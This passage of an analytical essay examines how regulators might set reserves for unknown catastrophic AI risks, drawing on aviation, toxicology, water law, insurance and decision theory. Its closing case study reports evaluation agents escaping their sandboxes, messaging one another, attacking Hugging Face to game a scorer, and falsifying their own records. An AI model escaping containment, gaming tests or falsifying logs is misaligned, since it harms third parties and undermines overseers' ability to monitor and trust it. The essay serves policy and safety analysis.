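The FAA kept the figure of one in a billion and added separate limits for hidden failures. In an example from its guidance, a hidden fault has a 1 in 250 chance of being present, and a second failure has a 1 in 4 million chance of happening during a flight. The chance of both is one in a billion, so the combination would be acceptable on average. It fails the new test because the chance that the hidden fault is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA used experience to improve the rules around the convention, but did not gain a better estimate of how many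 catastrophic failures an aircraft can have.

The convention also has limits that matter for AI. The Joint Aviation Authorities said that their method did not directly apply to software, because nobody could assess the number or kinds of errors left after testing. Aviation engineers instead control software errors through development procedures, which are stricter where an error could do more harm. The FAA warns that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews or maintenance workers. The one-in-a-billion figure is meant for "statistically controllable" causes, such as the failure of a component with a known failure rate. Unknown AI hazards are much more like software errors and human mistakes than like these component failures.

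A convention can nevertheless spread to new technologies. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. The calculation behind the limit still assumes 100 failure conditions in "a typical large aircraft".

### Ten times ten

Toxicologists had more success in testing their convention. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended the hundredfold margin between animal and human doses that regulators still often use. They acknowledged that no scientific or mathematical method could provide an absolute value, but thought a margin of 100 would make food additives reasonably safe while still letting manufacturers use the chemicals they needed.

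Toxicologists later explained the 100 as the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and the other for differences among people. Even after the fact, this explanation was useful because researchers could measure both kinds of difference.

An early study, *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (1983) by Michael Dourson and Jerry Stara, used data from 490 experiments on rats. It found that a factor of ten was large enough to cover differences in individual sensitivity in about 92% of cases. This was weak support for using a factor of ten to cover differences among people, since laboratory rats are much more alike than people are.

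In 1993 Andrew Renwick proposed dividing each factor of ten into two parts, one for differences in how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for differences in how strongly the tissues react to it. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a version of this scheme, and in 2005 it published guidance on replacing one part of the default with measurements for a particular chemical.

For example, the default for differences between animals and people is 4 × 2.5 = 10. Suppose researchers find that people remove a chemical from their blood half as fast as rats do, so that the same dose leaves twice as much in the body. The 4 becomes a 2, the species factor falls to 5, and the total falls from 100 to 50. If people removed the chemical one-eighth as fast, the 4 would become an 8 and the total would rise to 200.

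In 2014 the WHO published guidance that replaces the single factors with probability distributions. The factor for human differences needed to protect all but the most sensitive 1% of people has a median of about 10 and a 90% range of about 2 to 42. The conventional factor of 10 was therefore a good guess at the median, but it would be too small for nearly half of chemicals if the aim were to protect 99% of people.

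In 1996, the US Congress added another convention by requiring an extra tenfold margin for pesticides in food to protect infants and children. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe. Congress set this default without having to prove that ten was right for every pesticide, and it required evidence from anyone who wanted a smaller margin.

A regulator could write the same kind of rule for an AI reserve, but would find it harder to specify what evidence could justify reducing it. Toxicologists improved their factors by dividing them into named differences and measuring each one. AI analysts can't do the same with a reserve for unknown hazards, because any hazard they could name and measure would no longer be unknown.

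### Ten percent of a reservoir

American water law has the margin that most resembles a reserve in form. Where ordinary pollution controls aren't enough, the Clean Water Act requires states to set a "total maximum daily load" (TMDL), a limit on how much of a pollutant a body of water may receive. The state divides this amount among the sources of pollution. The limit must include a margin of safety for "any lack of knowledge concerning the relationship between effluent limitations and water quality", but Congress did not specify the margin's size.

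New York State applied the law to New York City's drinking-water reservoirs, where phosphorus from sewage and farmland was feeding algae. The National Academies describe how the state converted its guideline of 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre into a "critical load", the amount a reservoir could receive in a year. The state then subtracted 10% as a margin of safety.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued in court that no scientific or mathematical basis supported a margin of 10% rather than any other percentage. In 1998, a district court found a genuine dispute about whether the margin was sufficient and wanted more explanation from EPA, which had approved the limits (Environmental Law Reporter, 1998). The court later ruled for EPA, and NRDC appealed.

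The appeals court upheld the 10% margin in 2001, in an opinion reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter as *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Muszynski* (2002). EPA had told the court that no standard method existed for choosing a margin, so it had relied on professional judgement and on the close match between measured phosphorus levels and those the state's model predicted. The judges conceded that this left EPA with "an uncomfortable degree of discretion". But they thought that demanding a rigorous method would stop EPA from acting on clear dangers whose size it couldn't calculate.

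The ruling established only that the margin was lawful. The law did not let the judges substitute their own judgement for EPA's, so they asked whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error, not whether the margin was a good estimate. They applied the same standard to EPA's decision to measure phosphorus by the year, and sent that part of the case back because EPA had not explained how an annual limit allowed for seasonal changes.

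There were good reasons to doubt that 10% was enough. New York accepted its model's results if the predicted phosphorus concentration was within 20% of the measured one. If the true concentration were 20% higher than predicted, a reservoir supposedly at 90% of its critical load would really be at 108%.

The state had also taken its guideline of 20 micrograms from a standard for recreational water, which was based on surveys of how lake users judged the water's appearance. It admitted that drinking water might need a stricter standard. If the right figure were 15, the critical load would be about a quarter lower, assuming that load and concentration rise in proportion, and a 10% margin would not cover that error either.

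In the same year as the ruling, a National Research Council committee examined the programme for Congress. Its report, *Assessing the TMDL Approach to Water Quality Management*, urged EPA to stop choosing margins arbitrarily and to base them on an analysis of the uncertainty in each case. Kenneth Reckhow, whose model New York had used to estimate its phosphorus loads, chaired the committee. Its advice was compatible with the ruling, which addressed whether EPA had broken the law rather than how large the margin should be.

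The judges said NRDC's challenge would have been stronger if EPA had ignored a widely used and reliable method for setting the margin. So better science could make an arbitrary number harder to defend in court. The judges were also reassured that New York planned to revise its limits as it collected more data. But EPA had already approved the second set of limits by the time of the ruling, and did not deny NRDC's claim that most of the original objections applied to them too.

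Outsiders can keep pressing for changes when a promised review changes little. In 2008 the Conservation Law Foundation sued EPA over its approval of phosphorus limits for Lake Champlain in Vermont. EPA's *2002 Lake Champlain TMDL Disapproval Decision* (2015) lists an inadequate margin of safety among the flaws the group alleged. EPA eventually reversed its approval, although the margin was only one of several issues.

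An AI regulator might also persuade a court to accept a reserve of 40 in a million if it explained its reasons honestly and a law required some margin for ignorance. Without such a law, it would be in a weaker position than EPA.

### Events not in data

Actuaries at European insurers add an allowance for "events not in data", meaning events missing from the insurer's records. Since 2016, the Solvency II directive has required insurers to set aside enough money to cover their best estimate of future claims, defined as the average of all possible future cash flows, weighted by probability. An insurer with twenty years of records may never have seen the worst kinds of claim, so an average based only on those records will tend to be too low. The allowance is meant to correct for this, but the directive does not give a percentage.

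Dreksler and colleagues discuss several ways of setting the allowance in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2013). In one common method, the actuary assumes that the records represent only the lower part of the full range of outcomes. If they cover a proportion p of that range, and claims follow a lognormal distribution (a curve with a long tail of large losses), the actuary multiplies the average from the records by

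p / Φ(z − σ).

Here σ measures how widely claims vary on a logarithmic scale, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the point below which a proportion p of that distribution lies.

If σ is 0.5, an actuary who thinks the records cover 99% of possible outcomes would add about 2.5%, while one who thinks they cover 95% would add about 8.7%. The formula is exact, but its result depends on a judgement about what the records leave out. An actuary can instead list missing scenarios and estimate them one by one, but that list may be incomplete too. Copying a percentage from other insurers only replaces the actuary's judgement with theirs.

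The directive requires insurers to compare their estimates regularly with experience and correct any systematic error. They must also justify their provisions to the supervisor on request, and the supervisor can order an increase if the calculation breaks the rules.

These comparisons work best for common claims. If an allowance covers events that happen once in 50 years, an insurer has about an 82% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a decade without one is poor evidence that the allowance is too large. Insurers can pool their records, but one event may hit many of them at once, as the Covid-19 pandemic did.

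An insurer can usually survive an allowance that turns out to be too small. Solvency II also requires it to hold enough capital to withstand all but the worst year in 200. Before these rules existed, the insurance market Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly because of old policies that covered asbestos and pollution. Many of its individual investors were ruined, but the market reorganised and survived.

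### When does a convention improve?

Toxicologists made the most progress because they could compare many chemicals and collect data directly relevant to their factors. International bodies then used the results to revise the guidance. Aviation regulators also had extensive experience, but it mostly provided evidence about aircraft safety as a whole, so they kept the count of 100 without anyone showing that it was right.

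| Field | Comparable cases | After a serious error | Evidence about the size of the allowance | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Very large numbers of flights | Investigators find the cause and other aircraft keep flying | Little | Aviation authorities |
| Chemicals | Many chemicals, with data from animals and people | People may be harmed, but regulators can lower the dose | Considerable | National regulators and international bodies |
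| Water pollution | Many lakes and reservoirs | Damage may last for years, but regulators can tighten the limit | Some, from comparing predictions with measurements | States and EPA |
| Insurance | Many claims but few extreme years | Capital usually absorbs the loss | Little for the rarest events | Insurers, under supervision |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Few or no catastrophes, more small incidents | Depends on the size of the catastrophe | Almost none | Nobody yet, for a total risk budget |

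AI regulators would have trouble collecting enough comparable cases, partly because a catastrophic risk budget is meant to be so small. If the true risk were 400 in a million per year, four times the invented budget, the average wait for a catastrophe would still be 2,500 years. By contrast, a fleet of airliners flying 50 million hours a year at the Concorde target of one severe system accident per ten million hours would have about five such accidents a year. At four times that rate, it would have about twenty, and regulators would notice almost immediately.

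Smaller incidents would provide more data. If developers had to keep dated lists of hazards, a regulator could adjust the reserve as the record of surprises grew, and would at least learn which developers were often surprised. But the regulator would have to assume that small incidents are a guide to catastrophes and that experience with one model applies to the next. Toxicologists similarly extrapolate from rats to people, but they have been able to check that assumption for many chemicals.

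Whether society could survive an error depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the Lauda Air crash killed over four times that many people. After an AI disaster of that size, investigators could study what happened and regulators could change the rules, as they do in aviation. They might be unable to do so after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, so a reserve for disasters on that scale would have to be large enough from the start.

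Legislators could more easily create a body to revise the number. The EU's AI Office already receives reports on companies' safety margins, but it doesn't administer a total risk budget. The body would have to work much faster than aviation regulators did after Lauda Air, because developers often replace their models within a year. It could review the reserve before each major new model and raise it when developers had repeatedly missed hazards. Lowering it would be harder to justify, because a few years could easily pass without a catastrophe even if the reserve were far too small.

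## Can a range or a break-even test replace a single number?

A regulator who may never learn whether a reserve is the right size could state a range instead. Suppose the regulator in the invented budget says only that the margin ratio lies between 0.5 and 4. The known hazards carry a risk of 60 in a million, so the missing ones carry between 30 and 240, and the total is between 90 and 300. This range avoids false precision, but it includes the target of 100, so somebody still has to decide whether the system may operate.

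### Beliefs that cover a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from, and "between 10% and 80%" seems to fit the evidence better than 54% does. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce think that even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to give a precise answer, because the evidence doesn't support one. They represent the belief as the set of all probabilities the evidence leaves open.

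Ellsberg's urn shows how a set of probabilities can explain choices that no single probability fits. The probability of drawing red is exactly one third, while the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg asked people about the bets informally, and some who preferred the known odds kept to their choices even after he explained that they were breaking Savage's rules. He reported that Savage himself was one of them. Later researchers found the same aversion to unknown odds in experiments with real money.

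In *Maximin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a rule that produces this pattern. A person works out the average value of an option under every probability in the set and judges the option by the lowest result. If C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is, the value of option f is

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over every p in C.

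Suppose a winning bet on the urn pays $90. The person prefers red to black because a bet on red is worth $30, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. The person also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because the first bet is worth $60, while the second could be worth as little as $30. These two choices puzzled Savage's followers.

### Three ways to decide with a range

A regulator who applies the worst-case rule to the invented budget uses the ratio of 4. The total is then 300 in a million, three times the target, so the regulator rejects the system. To meet the target under this rule, the developer would have to cut known risk to 20 in a million.

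This may seem too pessimistic, since the total could also be 90. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, describes a rule that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If w is the weight on the worst case, the regulator accepts the system when

300w + 90(1 − w) ≤ 100,

which means that w can be no more than 10/210, or about 4.8%. Even a regulator who paid very little attention to the worst case would therefore turn the system down.

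The weighted rule is not much of an alternative to a single number, because with this range a weight of w always gives the same answer as a margin ratio of 0.5 + 3.5w.

| Weight on the worst case | Equivalent margin ratio | Total risk if known risk is 60 | Ceiling on known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 90 | 67 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 111 | 54 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 195 | 31 |
| 100% | 4 | 300 | 20 |

Whoever chooses the weight therefore chooses the size of the reserve. Still, the rule separates what the evidence allows from how cautious the regulator wants to be, while a single figure of 40 combines them. Analysts could judge the first and elected officials could decide the second. But nobody can measure the right amount of caution, so critics could call the weight arbitrary too.

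Robust satisficing doesn't need a weight. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso, 2011) recommends the option that stays good enough over the widest range of mistaken assumptions. In the invented budget, "good enough" means a total of at most 100. The present system meets that standard for any margin ratio up to 0.67. Cutting known risk to 40 would raise that limit to 1.5, and cutting it to 25 would raise it to 3.

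Releasing nothing is the most robust choice by this measure, so the regulator also has to set a minimum for the system's usefulness and look for the most robust version that meets it. If the developer couldn't get below 40 without making the product useless, the regulator would still have to judge whether tolerating a ratio of 1.5 is enough.

Farber also mentions a more elaborate model, by Peter Klibanoff and colleagues, in which decision-makers say how likely each candidate probability is to be right and how much they dislike not knowing. This model uses the whole range instead of just its ends. But Farber notes that deeply uncertain people may be unable to supply those likelihoods.

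### Starting from the decision

NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, defines break-even analysis as estimating the smallest value of the unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. An agency that can't measure a rule's benefit asks how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile, and then whether it is plausibly that large.

In the invented budget, the total risk is K(1 + r), where K is the known risk and r the margin ratio. It reaches the target T when

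r = (T − K) / K = 40/60 ≈ 0.67.

With a break-even test, the regulator only has to judge whether the analysts missed more than two thirds as much risk as they found, rather than estimate the exact amount they missed. The spaceflight ratios of missed to found risk are at least 1 for any new system, so a regulator who accepts them would conclude that the analysts missed more than this threshold. A developer who disagrees would have to show that its analysts find a much larger share of the risk than rocket engineers did.

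A break-even test can support a decision even when estimates differ widely. The experts' forecasts left 210 in a million for hazards off the list if AI progress is slow, and 1,340 in a million if it is rapid. Both figures are far above the break-even value of 40 in a million, so a regulator who trusts the forecasts can decide without predicting the speed of AI progress.

Regulators more often use the method to weigh costs against benefits, and they could do that here without a fixed target. Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution would halve the risk from missing hazards and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the precaution costs $100 million a year, it pays for itself as long as the risk from missing hazards is at least 20 in a million. The regulator's range for that risk is 30 to 240 in a million, so the precaution is worthwhile throughout the range. At $2 billion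 a year, the break-even value is 400 in a million, and the precaution isn't worthwhile anywhere in the range. At $1 billion a year, the break-even value is 200 in a million, which falls inside the range, so the test is inconclusive.

US agencies have used break-even analysis for years under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The 2003 version advises agencies to consider this test, under the name "threshold analysis", when they can't quantify an important effect. The Biden administration replaced that version in 2023. According to Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the government rescinded the replacement in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 text. In Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), Farber called the 2003 guidance on uncertain catastrophes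 vague and doubted that it was state of the art even when it was new.

The Department of Transportation had to appeal to benefits it could not quantify to justify a rule on rear visibility in cars, which was meant to stop drivers from reversing over people they couldn't see. As Sunstein explains, many of the victims are very young children, and the driver is sometimes the child's own parent. The usual value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, leaves out that parent's lifelong anguish. With a break-even test, regulators judge whether sparing people such experiences is worth at least the gap between the rule's costs and its measurable benefits.

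Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is the leading advocate of the break-even test. In *Nonquantifiable* (2013), he finds it most useful when an agency can state a lower or upper bound. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2014), he adds that in rare cases an agency knows too little even for this, and that some version of the worst-case rule may then be the best it can do while it gathers information. Farber points out that the budget office treats the test as one aid among several, whereas Sunstein would let it settle nearly every case in which uncertainty prevents a full calculation.

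### Are the ends of a range any firmer than a point?

Agencies turn to break-even analysis when they can't make a reliable estimate. Farber thinks the same officials may not be able to estimate the highest and lowest possible values reliably either. Groups tend to silence dissenters, and officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident tend to dismiss the danger. Farber lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including the use of airliners as weapons and a tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns. Overlooking such possibilities would make the top of a range too low.

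The result for the invented budget is sensitive to both ends of the range. If the regulator raised the lower end from 0.5 to 0.7, even the best case would be 102, and the system would fail whatever weight the regulator gave the worst case. Raising the upper end from 4 to 9 would lower the worst-case ceiling on known risk from 20 to 10. Benjamin and colleagues give no ratio between 0 and 1, so the lower end of 0.5 has no better support than the original reserve of 40.

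Break-even analysis is less vulnerable to this objection, because the threshold stays at 0.67 however far the range extends. The regulator only has to know whether the true ratio is above or below that threshold. If the regulator is confident that the ratio is at least 1, a mistake about whether the range ends at 4 or 9 doesn't matter.

A break-even test can mislead a regulator who asks only what is most likely. Farber warns about cases in which the harm will probably be below the threshold but has a small chance of being far above it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ratio is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 9. The system will probably meet the target, with a total of 90, but the average total is 141. A regulator who approved it because the ratio was "probably below 0.67" would ignore most of the danger.

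Wide ranges also leave many systems undecided. With ratios from 0.5 to 4, a system passes at every ratio if its known risk is 20 or less, and fails at every ratio if its known risk is above about 67. The invented system, at 60, falls in between. The regulator needs a default for such systems. Refusing them all amounts to the worst-case rule with its ceiling of 20, while approving them all amounts to a ceiling of about 67.

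Refusing by default could still work better than a fixed reserve if developers were allowed to rebut the refusal. To operate at 60, a developer would have to show that the ratio is below 0.67, perhaps using dated lists of hazards that later incidents had seldom shown to be incomplete. A fixed reserve of 40 gives developers no such incentive to find out how complete their lists are.

Some people would treat every value in the range as equally likely, which Sunstein rejects as arbitrary. This method is supposed to assume nothing about which values are more likely, but in the budget its result depends on how the range is expressed. If every margin ratio from 0.5 to 4 is equally likely, the average total is 195 in a million. The same range can be expressed as the share of the total risk that comes from missing hazards, which is a third at a ratio of 0.5 and four fifths at a ratio of 4. If every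 share between those two is equally likely, the average total is about 155 in a million.

Farber also objects that break-even tests encourage officials to think only in terms of yes and no. The Justice Department's national standards to prevent prison rape passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stronger ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a system whose break-even ratio looked comfortably high, and never ask whether a cheap change would have made it much safer. Robust satisficing is better in this respect because it compares several versions of a system.

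### Elga's two bets

Elga describes imprecise beliefs sympathetically but concludes that a perfectly rational person wouldn't have them. Elga's argument uses two bets on some statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow." Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Someone offers you A and then immediately B, and you know about both in advance. If you take both, you gain $5 whether or not H is true.

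Suppose your probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. If you judge each bet separately by its worst case, A is worth −$5 (at 80%) and B is worth −$7.50 (at 10%), so you refuse both and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. A person with a single probability can't make this mistake. A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%, so that person would always accept at least one.

A regulator could do something similar. Suppose licensing a system gains society $15 million if its developer's list of hazards is nearly complete and loses $10 million if the list has large gaps. Suppose also that a search for missing hazards gains $15 million if the list has large gaps and loses $10 million if it is nearly complete. A regulator who judged each proposal by its own worst case might refuse the licence because the list could have large gaps, and refuse to pay for the search because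 the list could be nearly complete.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this result and rejects them all. One is to bet as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But someone who objects to a precise probability because the evidence is too thin should object just as much to a precise betting price. The same objection applies to the weighted rule. Another is to say that each refusal is reasonable on its own but refusing both bets is not. Elga replies that, for a person who cares only about money, taking or refusing B has the same consequences whether or not they have already refused A.

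Other philosophers have defended imprecise beliefs. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with such beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's case falls short.

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to apply the worst-case rule to the whole plan. Taking both bets gives $5 in every case, taking neither gives nothing, and taking only one has a negative worst case, so taking both is best under the rule. The person also has a reason to carry out the plan, because after taking A, taking B is the only way to replace a possible loss with a certain $5. A regulator who considered the licence and the search together would approve both for the same reason. This works well when one body makes both decisions and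 can anticipate them, but it helps less if one agency grants licences and another pays for research.

Even if Elga is right, the argument only supports using one figure consistently and doesn't establish which figure to use. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise probabilities. A regulator could be consistent by adopting a margin ratio as a rule and applying it to both licences and research budgets.

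Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes a more practical case for single probabilities. Analysts should combine statistics, tests, data from similar systems and expert judgement into one probability for each class of scenario, and decision-makers should express their caution separately, in how they value the outcomes. In one example, an AI system helps manage the risk of cyberattacks. Its designers must make its attitude to risk visible and adjustable so that it can match the operators' own. If they built in a worst-case rule that the operators didn't share, the system might recommend shutting down a network at every plausible warning. But the method starts from a list of known classes of failure, so it gives no probability for hazards outside that list.

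### What a refusal gives up

The simplest worst-case rule, usually called maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million, with no known probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. The rule is even less useful for a catastrophic risk budget. Almost any powerful AI system could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so a regulator who looked only at the worst outcome of each release would refuse a system with a total risk of 1 in a million as readily as one with a risk of 300 in a million.

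Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is more discriminating because it uses the worst probability in the set but still counts the benefits. Suppose the invented system is worth $5 billion a year and a catastrophe would again cost $10 trillion. At the worst probability in the set, 300 in a million, the average loss is $3 billion a year. This is $2 billion less than the benefit, so a regulator using the rule would approve the system. The same regulator rejected it earlier because the budget has a fixed target and doesn't count benefits. The criticism that worst-case reasoning ignores what people lose by refusing a system therefore applies to maximin and fixed targets, but not to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

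The answer depends heavily on how much the regulator values avoiding a catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, and the regulator counted each death at $9 million, the loss would be $7.2 quadrillion. An annual risk of 300 in a million would then mean an average loss of about $2.2 trillion a year, and a risk of 90 in a million would mean about $650 billion. Few AI systems could produce enough benefit to justify even the smaller loss.

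Sunstein draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adapted an argument by John Rawls to say when maximin is reasonable. People must have no reliable probabilities, find the worst outcome unacceptable, care little about what they would give up to avoid it, and face a realistic threat. AI fits the third condition poorly, since Sunstein thinks that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. It is also hard to show that unknown hazards meet the fourth condition, because nobody can check whether an undescribed threat is realistic.

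Sunstein also worries that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes might spend so much to eliminate even one of them that it has nothing left for other hazards that are very bad and 90% likely. An AI regulator who spent most of the budget guarding against unlisted hazards could likewise neglect the biological attacks and cyberattacks already on the list.

Despite these concerns, Sunstein accepts that regulators may sometimes use the worst-case rule. It makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their potential gains are similar, and choosing caution sacrifices fairly little. Regulators can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold without any probabilities. Sunstein offers no formula for the hardest cases, but considers strong protective measures reasonable against a possible catastrophe when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and names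 AI as an example.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the law professor Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI more confidently. Tokson argues that governments have long regulated risks they could not quantify, such as pandemics and genetic modification, and that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. The argument relies on a survey in which, Tokson writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Answers to such questions vary with the wording, but even a much lower figure would be far above anything in the invented budget.

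Tokson defended a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, and accepted that regulation could be wrong if the lost innovation outweighed the harm prevented. Worst-case reasoning supports such requirements fairly well because developers can meet them and still release their products. It supports a ceiling of 20 in a million much less well, because that ceiling could keep a valuable system off the market on the basis of a margin ratio taken from rocketry.

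## Can qualitative triggers do the job instead?

Basic safety requirements, which worst-case reasoning supports fairly well, don't depend on an agreed probability. A regulator could go further and drop the risk budget. Instead of holding back 40 in a million, it could write precaution triggers, which are conditions stated in advance that require a protective step once somebody finds they are met. It could also permanently limit how much harm a system can do. To replace a reserve, these rules would have to work against hazards that nobody has named, and early enough to matter. Outsiders would also need a way to check compliance, and the regulator shouldn't use the rules to hide a number it was unwilling to state.

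### Thresholds, triggers and standing limits

The capability thresholds in AI companies' policies are triggers tied to named hazards. A developer can test whether a model reaches them before release, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the tests. But the thresholds don't cover unlisted hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems. A threshold can also imply a numerical limit on acceptable risk without stating it. A developer who adds safeguards once a model completes 50 of 100 laboratory tasks has accepted the risk from a model that completes 49, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

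Other triggers don't name a hazard:

- a surprising capability: a system does something its developer believed it couldn't do
- a near miss: a safeguard fails, but nobody suffers serious harm
- a failed forecast: a recorded prediction about the system turns out to be wrong
- the loss of a monitoring method: the developer can no longer rely on a technique for seeing what the system is doing.

Any of these events suggests that the developer understands the system less well than it thought, so its list of hazards may be incomplete. An outsider can verify a failed forecast if the developer filed it beforehand, but would struggle to check whether a capability really surprised anyone. None of these triggers helps if a hazard gives no visible sign before it causes a catastrophe.

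These triggers don't entirely avoid numbers either. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that pausing a project costs $100 million. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 10 in a million. A developer who pauses after a near miss but not after an unexpected test score is acting as though a pause lowers the chance by more than that after the near miss and by less after the test score. But two colleagues who estimate the reduction after a near miss at 50 and 5,000 in a million can agree to pause without settling their disagreement, since both estimates exceed 10 in a million. They would have to settle it if they needed to enter a single figure in a budget.

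A standing limit applies all the time, so it doesn't depend on a warning. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety engineering goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI developer could release a system to a few users first, keep the ability to withdraw it and undo its effects, or put several independent layers of defence around it.

Staged release limits the damage from an unlisted hazard but may not reveal it. Suppose a system has an unknown fault that causes a serious incident once per million user-days on average. If 10,000 people use it daily for 30 days, the chance of at least one incident in those 300,000 user-days is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If the developer took a month without incidents as proof of safety and then released the system to a million daily users, the fault would cause about 30 incidents on average in the following month. A hazard that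 arises only when millions of people use the system wouldn't show up in the trial.

Layers of defence are much stronger if they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 1 time in a million. If they also share a weakness that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. An inspector can easily count the layers but may not see a weakness they share. Deciding that three layers are enough also depends on a judgement about these probabilities, even if nobody writes it down.

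### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software security flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human direction, and each ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact one another or use the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most seemed to be looking for information about the test's scoring system so they could trick it.

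The attack had fairly mundane origins. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. Agents that couldn't complete a task rarely gave up, and some looked for help outside the sandbox.

A capability threshold would have been of little use, because the break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how capable the models were, before the result could lead to any precaution. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity as a dangerous capability, but it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to make the test accurate.

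Triggers that don't name a hazard could have fired much earlier. METR's investigators focused on July 7 to 13, so the earlier dates in this table come from an OpenAI technical report.

| Date | What people noticed | Possible trigger | Timing relative to the break-in, which began on July 11 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Surprising capability, near miss | About six weeks before | Training and testing continued |
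| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents that were using a message board during a test | Near miss | 14 days before | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | Near miss | 6 days before | Closed the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Near miss | 8 days after | Stopped the tests and investigated |
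| Mid-August | METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own records | Loss of a monitoring method | About 5 weeks after | Had already shut down the main model |

If OpenAI had recorded its assumption that isolated agents could not communicate, a failed-forecast trigger would also have fired in May. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

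Acting in May would probably have helped more than acting in July. OpenAI trained the agents behind the July message board while an earlier board was in use. It later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. By July 5, security staff could close the routes that agents had already used, but the model may have learned to look for others. Agents found a new route to the internet on July 8, the day after testing resumed.

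People at OpenAI had noticed the warnings, but they had no rule for what to do next. A rule written in advance could have barred the company from resuming the tests until somebody had explained how isolated agents were communicating. It would also have had to ensure that the right people got the information, since the leaders of the July 5 response did not know how significant the message board was.

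Outsiders would have had trouble checking any of this at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) listed among the main findings that OpenAI had not known about the attack. METR's investigators later received more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning, but about 7% of those they examined were false in places. The falsifications they saw were small and meant to fool the automatic scorer, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

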